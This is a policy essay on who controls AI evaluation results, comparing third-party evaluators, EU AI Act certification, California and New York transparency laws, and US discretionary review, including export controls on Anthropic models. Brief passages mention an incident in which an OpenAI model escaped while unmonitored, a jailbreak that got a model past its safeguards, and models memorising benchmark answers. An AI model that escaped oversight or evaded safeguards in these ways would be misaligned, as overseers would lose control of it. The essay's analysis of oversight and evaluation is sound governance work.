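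A full review is mandatory only if the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the company. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can determine that the omissions are that extensive.

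Under these conditions, if a model could help a skilled team design a new virus but could not automate AI research, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on it without a mandatory outside review. The company's July 2026 clarification of the research threshold therefore also affects when it has to bring in outside reviewers. The Trust can still request a review of any Risk Report, though that review may be private.

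For a full review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers see everything except material that Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the company's evidence and reasoning, explain where they disagree, and comment on whether the public redactions are reasonable. They may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

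The reviewers have no veto, and the timing further weakens their influence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before they share it with the board and the Trust, so the public comments may arrive more than a month after the decision. The report also covers models that are already publicly released. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust conduct theirs, and describes the practice as an experiment.

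METR has used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic had helped METR assess the claim by showing it non-public material.

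METR also handled its revision well. It published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR (2026) recommends the original, because it assesses the report as METR first received it. An appendix explains how the versions differ, and METR promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion. Because METR kept its first review public, readers can see what it thought before Anthropic changed the report.

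### Benchmark keepers

Some evaluators also maintain a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing many models, and publish the scores in a table. They can correct or remove a score without editing anything that belongs to the developer. ARC Prize keeps such a table, and METR used the same power when it lowered its estimate for GPT-5.4.

An evaluator has the most freedom once a model is on sale, because it can buy access like any other customer and publish without permission. If it later removes a score from its table, it withdraws its endorsement, but the developer can still print the old score in its system card, and the number stays in everyone else's documents.

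Keepers also control the questions. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on its other tasks. A model that does much better on the tasks outsiders have seen may have memorised some answers. When SecureBio runs private tests for developers, it does not share the solutions, and it reports only overall statistics so that developers cannot train their models to pass particular tasks.

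This secrecy protects the test, but it makes the keeper's mistakes harder to find. In the invented case, a developer that received only an overall score could not have identified the six broken tasks. It could only tell the keeper that the score looked too low and rely on the keeper to check. A keeper with the sole right to strike scores therefore needs a fair process for objections, preferably run by someone who did not write the questions.

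### What evaluators still need from developers

An evaluator can withdraw a result without anyone's help. It usually needs the transcripts to revise one, and it needs the same model snapshot to rerun the test. Only the developer can provide that snapshot before release, so an evaluator may be unable to repeat a test even if its contract gives it full control over its report.

Keeping the transcripts may be difficult. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that agreements should include rules for storing and deleting evaluators' notes, because these may contain company secrets. They warn that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence. If the developer holds the only copy of the logs, the evaluator may be free to issue a correction but unable to work out the correct score.

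According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), independence depends on the whole arrangement and not just the evaluator, including who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access, and whether participants can publish, repeat and continue their work. Kenya, for example, tested AI agents jointly with other countries, but its access came through that exercise, and the public record does not show how long the access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

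Time is often short as well. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 before its release was more than two weeks. That might be enough time to run a finished test, but it leaves little time to find a broken task, repair it and rerun the test. Kalkar and colleagues note that developers have demanded very short turnaround times, which makes it harder for evaluators to reach confident conclusions.

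The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that limited access can affect a report even when the evaluators write it themselves. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

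There was also too much material for people to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators themselves said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Editorial control could not have solved that problem, though more time and staff might have helped.

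OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. This may be the best evidence against relying on editorial control alone, because even without a threat from OpenAI, the evaluators knew that the next investigation would need some developer's consent.

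The November agreements offer more access than evaluators used to get. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists source code, training data and discussions with researchers among the resources the company will provide, depending on each assessor's needs. But this is less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said assessors would have access like an employee's.

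Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at the company contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

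Some of these limits are reasonable. Evaluators could take secrets to a rival, and a company that has just had several security failures has reason to be careful about who reads its internal messages. But an employee who wants to report a problem may not want the company to know about the conversation beforehand. An evaluator that sees only the people and documents the developer has selected can write an honest report and still miss the problem.

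Payment creates a less obvious kind of dependence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment conditional on the result. That protects the current report, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will fund the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

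Evaluators can be biased even when they aren't paid. Kalkar and colleagues point out that many of them share professional networks, friends and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. Some might also want to find danger, because an alarming result attracts attention or supports a policy they favour. An evaluator with full control over its result could refuse to correct a mistake out of self-interest, just as a developer could. It is still better for the evaluator to have that control than the developer, but other people need some way to challenge the result.

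Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure that would deal with much of this. The evaluator would record its plan before testing, including the evidence it needs, and justify any later changes. If the developer refused access, an impartial arbitrator would make a binding decision. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. Companies would pay for evaluations but would not choose their evaluator.

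The developer could then dispute the findings or fix the problem, and the evaluator would test the fix and check that it had not caused new faults. A panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work would examine technical disputes. Any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the record. In the invented test, the panel could hear the evaluator's case for removing the four copied answers and the developer's case about the missing file, and neither side could quietly settle the matter alone.

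For now, developers can mostly decide whether to have a third-party assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms use them "where appropriate". A developer that dislikes an evaluator's rules can look for another evaluator or go without one.

Even an evaluator with good access and full control over its report does not control the release. It could publish its result of 52, refuse every edit and issue its own correction later. The developer's committee could still read the report, decide that the evaluator had given too much weight to a few easy tasks, and recommend release that afternoon.

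## The view that a certifying body should decide under law

If the law required developers to get a certificate before selling a model, the committee could not release the model that afternoon on its recommendation alone. A body outside the company would first have to find that the model met the legal requirements.

The main attraction of this view is that everyone can read the requirements in advance. Suppose a law set the limit in the invented hacking test at half the tasks and specified how to treat copied answers and broken tasks. The developer and the evaluator could then look up whether the right score was 48 out of 100 or 48 out of 94, and neither could choose the method after seeing which one gave the answer it wanted.

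The law would also settle who decides. When OpenAI released Astra, readers could not tell which person or group had judged its safeguards adequate. A certificate has a named issuer, which earns nothing from sales of the product. An issuer that refuses or withdraws a certificate has to give reasons. The developer can then fix the fault or, because certifiers also make mistakes, appeal.

A legal requirement also binds competitors. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment, arguing that careful developers who pause lose out to careless ones. A developer that must wait for a certificate loses less if its rivals must wait too, at least in countries where the law applies.

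The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a law, but it requires outside certificates for only a few kinds of AI product, and those requirements do not apply yet. The general-purpose models behind ChatGPT and Claude do not need a certificate.

### Which systems need an outside assessment

The Act treats models and systems differently. A model is what comes out of training, while a system is a product built with it, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Only "high-risk" systems need a conformity assessment, which is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

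A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, law enforcement or biometrics (identifying or sorting people by their faces, voices or other physical traits). It can also be high-risk because it has a safety role in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, if that product needs an outside assessment.

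Sometimes the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, assesses the system itself. Otherwise it needs a notified body, usually a private testing or certification firm. National authorities must first check the firm, designate it and report it to the European Commission and the other member states, according to *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

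The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the division of work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets out the dates and the current rules for regulated products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
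| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a private firm.

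Most of Annex III therefore relies on self-assessment. The maker of a hiring tool checks its own procedures and documents under *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and nobody outside the company issues a certificate. The developer still decides whether the tool complies, but it has to apply requirements it did not write, and regulators can challenge its conclusion later.

A provider can decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that much then depends on that first judgement and how well the provider documents it. Authorities can ask for the documentation and reclassify the system.

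A provider can assess its own biometric system only if official standards exist and it has followed them in full. Until the standards are ready, every biometric provider needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. These assessors therefore have the most authority during the period before there are official standards to guide their decisions.

The Act's coverage of products also has gaps. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that most custom-made medical devices can avoid outside assessment under medical law, even when they belong to a dangerous class. The AI inside them is then not classed as high-risk, because that classification depends on whether the product needs outside assessment. Custom-made diagnostic software could therefore contribute to a death without ever having been subject to the Act's high-risk requirements.

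The Annex III requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them by 16 months because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. It did not postpone the articles on certificates, so those already apply, but the requirements a certificate is supposed to confirm are not yet binding.

Certification firms are preparing anyway. In March DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act. Accreditation shows that a firm is competent, but the firm also needs notification before it can issue certificates. Firms that already certify other regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act.

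### How a provider gets a certificate and can lose it

Under Annex VII of the Act, the provider submits to a notified body its technical documentation, including its test results, and a description of its quality management system (the procedures it uses to design, test and monitor its products). The notified body examines both.

A notified body can require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, it has to run suitable tests itself. No outside evaluator could order or carry out a re-run at OpenAI or Anthropic without the company's agreement. The notified body cannot change the figure in the provider's records. If the provider reports an error rate of 2% and the notified body measures 5%, the file contains both results, and the notified body decides whether the system meets the requirements.

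If the system meets the legal requirements, the notified body gives the provider a certificate. If not, the body refuses and explains why. When the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, because a better score on a repeated test would not fix the problem.

A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a regulated product. The provider can ask for an extension, which requires a re-assessment. This limits how long a test result can support a product on sale.

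If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. Under the European Commission's text of Article 44, the response must be proportionate, and the provider can keep its certificate by fixing the problem by a deadline the notified body sets. A restriction might allow a face-recognition system that failed in poor light to stay on sale for indoor use.

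The Act guarantees an appeal against these decisions but does not specify who hears it. The international standard that European accreditors prefer for this work, ISO/IEC 17065, requires certifiers to have their own appeals process, in which people who did not work on the case decide the appeal. That is a useful check, though weaker than an appeal to a separate authority.

Providers choose their notified body and pay its fees, so a provider that expects trouble from one could look for an easier one. Article 45, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, makes that harder by requiring notified bodies to tell each other about certificates they have refused, suspended, withdrawn or restricted. A second body can still reach a different conclusion, but it will know about the earlier decision.

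National authorities supervise the certifiers. Under Article 36 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, if a notified body loses its designation, the authority must review the effect on the certificates that body issued and report within three months. The authority must also order the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued, so a system's certificate can be suspended or withdrawn without the authority having tested the system itself.

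The 2026 amendments added a special case for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If the system needs an outside assessment, responsibility passes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the developer pays. The special case excludes regulated products, so in practice it mostly covers biometrics. If OpenAI sold a tool for identifying people in a crowd, it might need a certificate for the tool, but still not for the model inside it.

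### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A certificate covers the system that the notified body assessed, but software changes constantly. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, defines this as a change made after the system went on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect whether the system meets the requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

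Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system that spots banned fans at stadium entrances, and a notified body has certified the system. In tests, it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, which means four false alarms in a crowd of 40,000.

A year later the company swaps in a newer model. The overall false alarm rate falls to one in 20,000, or two per match. But one of those two now comes from the 2,000 women over 60 in the crowd, whose rate has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. The Act's requirements cover bias as well as accuracy, so the new model could affect compliance even though its overall rate is better.

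Before releasing the update, the company has to tell the notified body what it plans to change. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Here it would have good grounds to require a new assessment, unless the original assessment had allowed for such a swap.

The company would then repeat the tests of accuracy and bias. Schnurr notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules does not require repeating tests on aspects that a modification does not change. If the update did not affect the system's logs or its instructions for staff, the old evidence on those would remain valid. The original false-alarm rate would remain an accurate record of the old version.

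The company could have avoided the second assessment if the first had covered regular model updates and set a maximum false-alarm rate for every group of fans. An update within those limits would not have counted as a substantial modification. The Act makes a similar allowance for systems that continue to learn in use, provided that their documentation describes the changes in advance.

Schnurr observes that this lets providers choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad plan saves time, but it also lets the provider decide alone whether each update stays within the plan. A notified body that approves a vague plan therefore gives up much of its power over later versions.

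Providers that assess their own systems have no notified body to ask. Schnurr's example is a tool that a retailer uses to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it performance and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes probably count as a substantial modification. Anyone who makes such a modification becomes the provider of the modified system, so the retailer would have to do the new assessment, with help from the original vendor.

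Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the score needed to be shortlisted. Lowering the score requires no new code or data, yet it could change who gets an interview. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish examples on both sides of the line, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Without such examples, two honest providers could treat the same update differently.

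Assessing one product at a time can also miss faults that arise between products. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and another to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates after surgery. The alarm system uses the first system's risk scores to set its thresholds. An update to the first system stays within its approved plan and makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the unchanged alarm system now receives scores unlike those in its tests and may perform worse, even though both assessments would still be formally valid.

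Providers of older systems have a different incentive. A high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Redesigning an old product to make it safer could therefore subject a provider to all the requirements, which it could otherwise avoid by leaving the product alone.

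### What applies to general-purpose models

General-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude receive no certificate under the AI Act. No notified body assesses them, and no official has to approve them before release. There is also no assessed baseline for judging whether a change is a substantial modification.

Instead, their developers have duties that they carry out themselves. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have the heaviest duties. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined that July.

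A developer that signs the safety chapter has to write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and gives the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office should have the Model Report by the time of release, but the Office can accept a delay of up to 15 working days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report at once.

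The AI Office receives the report but does not approve it. If the invented developer argued in its report that strong safeguards made a score of 52 tolerable, it could submit the report and launch the model the same day.

The Code has stronger rules on revision. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or evidence that the original tests were poor. The update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why, and the developer should send it to the AI Office within five working days. For a developer's most capable models, the Code generally calls for an update at least every six months.

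If the developer is about to change the model in a way that undermines its earlier case, it must finish the new risk assessment before the changed version goes on the market. If someone discovers a fault in an old test, the model can stay on sale while the developer works on the update.

In the invented test, the duty would apply mainly to corrections that raise the score. Finding that six tasks were impossible would matter if the developer had relied on a score below 50%, because the corrected score of 51% is above the threshold. Finding four copied answers would probably not trigger an update, because it makes the model look less capable, though a developer has its own reasons to publish that kind of correction.

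The Code also carries less legal weight than an official standard. A company that follows an official standard gets a "presumption of conformity", but the European Union stated in the 2026 amendments that such codes do not give this legal benefit. Developers can still show how they comply by relying on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. In it, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. A regulator may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which could matter in a dispute.

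### What the Commission can do

The Commission's own powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough to judge a developer's compliance, Article 92 of the Act allows the AI Office to run its own evaluation of the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

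The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can also request access through the model's API or by other means, including source code, but it must give its reasons and set a deadline. Because a developer that refuses risks a fine, the Commission avoids the problem private evaluators have in getting access.

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before requiring any of these measures, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and developers can challenge them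 at the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission cannot use these powers to change a developer's score. If the developer reports 52 and the Commission's experts get 70, the developer's record still shows 52, but the Commission can act on its experts' result.

These powers also do not require a developer to wait for the AI Office to evaluate a model before releasing it. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. A possible recall gives a developer reason to be careful, but the first version of a dangerous model could be in use before the Commission's experts had written any tests.

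The boundary between testing and release is also unsettled. Developers often put unreleased models on public comparison sites such as LMArena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. Schnurr points out that the Act's exemption for pre-release testing does not cover tests in "real world conditions", and that general-purpose models, unlike high-risk systems, have no regulated route for such tests. If a public trial counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report is due before the developer has the feedback it sought.

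### California and New York

American states have done more to require publication than to require approval. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They can change it, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. SB 53 therefore lets the state enforce a safety policy that the company writes itself.

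A developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A substantially modified model needs a new report. In the EU, a notified body can decide whether a change to a certified system is substantial, while in California the developer sets out in its framework how it will decide.

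SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances does not break the law. A developer that cut a hacking score from 52 to 48 because it had honestly found four copied answers would probably be within the law, but probably not if it had removed four genuine successes to get below its threshold. The ban would not cover Astra's changing hallucination rate, because that figure was not about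 catastrophic risk.

Only California's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers. A company tempted to hide a bad result might worry more about the publicity and having to defend its records in court than about the fine.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires developers to publish a framework and report on new models, and it bans false statements. The governor signed it in December 2025, and as later amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

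Neither law lets an official change or withdraw a test result or order a re-run before release, and neither makes a developer wait for permission. A state can punish a company for publishing a misleading score, but the company itself has to correct it.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend a framework in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. They see this as a way to learn about the risks before fixing detailed rules. The argument is reasonable for a first law, but it depends on how well the government can check companies' claims. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, so it could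 have the same weakness.

### Whether the tests are good enough to certify against

Certification depends on being able to measure what the law requires, and critics argue that many AI tests are not good enough to do this. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes several faults in benchmarks. A model may have seen the answers in training. A test may become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between good models. A high score on an exam like the bar may reveal little about how well a model does legal work, and a fixed set of questions cannot show how a system behaves with real users over time.

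A legal requirement could make these faults last longer. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI suspected contamination and built a replacement test within weeks. If a law had required ExploitBench, a certifier might have had to keep using it until officials changed the rule. The EU postponed its own requirements partly because the standards for meeting them did not exist, which supports the critics.

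Certifiers respond that they can examine more than test scores. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, accept that a one-time inspection is not enough to assess a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. They argue that this makes it more important to assess the organisation behind the system, and to keep checking it while the product is in use.

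For the stadium system, auditors would ask whether the company tests each update on different groups of people, records complaints and acts on them. They would come back later to check that it does, and could run further tests. This kind of certificate depends on the company being able to notice when a test has stopped working, not on having one perfect benchmark.

The 2026 amendments moved in this direction for regulated products. An earlier draft added checks on the provider's quality management but dropped the explicit requirement to examine the technical documentation, including any tests by the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues objected that a certifier might then approve a system after looking only at the company's procedures. The final text requires both checks and continuing surveillance.

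Under the Act, providers that assess their own hiring or education systems have to check their quality management only once, and no outside body checks it afterward. If continuing surveillance is what makes an assessment reliable, as the certifiers argue, this is a weakness in the Act, because most of the uses in Annex III lack such surveillance.

The case for a certifying body is also less convincing for the most capable models. An audit can establish that a developer keeps its logs, investigates odd scores and repeats broken tests properly. Such an audit would have been useful at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident, when nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. But an audit cannot establish whether a new model could help someone design a virus, because that requires testing the model and interpreting the result. A certifier would face the same uncertain evidence as the developer,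 probably with less experience of the model.

Accreditation staff also have an institutional interest in more certification, although Jacobs and colleagues warn that passing an assessment will often not justify concluding that a product meets every safety requirement.

Ho and colleagues think the law should require continuing evaluation in real use, through methods such as pilot projects and randomised trials, by evaluators with enough funding and independence. They describe a law school that nearly signed an AI product licence that would have banned the school from conducting any "test or review". If the buyer had been a US federal agency, such a clause would have conflicted with procurement rules for sensitive uses. A law can protect the right to test a product without making its sale depend on any single score.

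That approach would suit a hiring tool, where a fault found in the first months of use can still be fixed for later applicants. It would be much less suitable for a model with dangerous biological knowledge, because a single user might cause the harm in those first months.

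## The view that governments should review models at their discretion

A government with discretion could stop a model before anyone used it, even if the danger was one that the published tests missed. Suppose intelligence officers learn on a Monday that a foreign hacking group has found a way around the safeguards of a model due out on Thursday. The model has passed every published test, because nobody knew of the method when the tests were written. An official with discretion could block the release that day, whereas a certifier would first have to find a requirement that the model failed, and there might not be one.

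The main argument for discretionary review is that dangers change faster than rules. Astra went from first suspicion to release within a month, while the EU delayed its own requirements by more than a year.

Governments also hold evidence that they cannot publish. A spy agency may know which networks an enemy is trying to enter and which defences still work. If it builds a hacking test from unpatched flaws in power-station software, publishing the test would give attackers a list of them. Publishing the pass mark would do less harm, but developers would then know exactly how weak a model had to look to pass. A reviewer may therefore have good reasons to keep a test secret, and sometimes to say little about why a model failed it.

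A government can also act on what it finds, for instance by patching its own systems before the model is released. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, described such a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. Developers would share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, giving officials time to identify threats and coordinate a response. The plan needs no new law and, as the think tank describes it, includes no veto. The US began 2026 with roughly this arrangement, but by the end of June officials were influencing who could use which model and when.

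### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department, does this testing for the US government. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it early in President Trump's second term. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models to test before release.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with such agreements to five. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers often weaken or remove the safeguards on the versions they hand over. Edwards (2026) adds in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements let the government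 test models again after release, work in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies.

The terms NIST announced cover testing and research, but not permission to release. If CAISI had run its own hacking tasks on the invented model and scored it 70 out of 100, it could have warned the developer, but the developer could still have released the model with the outside evaluator's score of 52 in the system card.

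CAISI also had little standing inside the government. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the center hired a director who lasted only days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since.

### The June order

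On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to complete two tasks in consultation with other officials.

They had to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the country's electronic spying agency, determines whether a model has crossed that threshold.

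They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model in training was covered, and could then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" got it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. A partner might be a bank or a power company, which could use the model to look for holes in its own software before criminals had access to it.

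The order gives a developer that disagrees with the NSA director no way to appeal, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn which tasks its model solved. The order has no procedure for correcting a faulty result or repeating a test.

The law firm Freshfields notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, which gives the agencies wide discretion over the order's scope. But the tests measure only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing biological viruses would fall outside the order's process. That is an odd gap if discretion is meant to catch dangers that nobody foresaw.

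The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". The legal site Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a scheme without a statute, and that courts would have stopped an attempt. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

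### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, directing it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The ban included foreign employees of US companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing the government for records.

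Anthropic cut off all its users because it could not check their nationality at scale, although the letter did not order a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains this in a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, pointed out that the controls came before the new classified testing process could exist, and that the order had given Commerce only a consultative role in it. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards, apparently triggered the controls, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

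If that is right, the episode supports both sides. The tests behind a certificate issued the month before might have missed the jailbreak, while an official with discretion could respond to it at once. But outsiders could not tell whether this jailbreak was worse than those people regularly find in other models, because the government had published no standard to compare it with.

The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce first let an undisclosed group of trusted partners back onto Mythos 5, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Legion LegalTech had sued the government a week earlier, on 23 June. An order this short can have most of its effect before a court has time to consider it.

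### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman called it "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI also said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

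OpenAI waited 12 days for approval, although nobody has pointed to a law that required it to. A government review can delay a release without legal force if the developer expects trouble for ignoring it, and OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models in an afternoon.

The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework at the end of July. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the document or said what measures it would use or when companies would start. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, officials had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which submitted joint edits. Three of the developers most likely to undergo the review therefore helped to write its terms.

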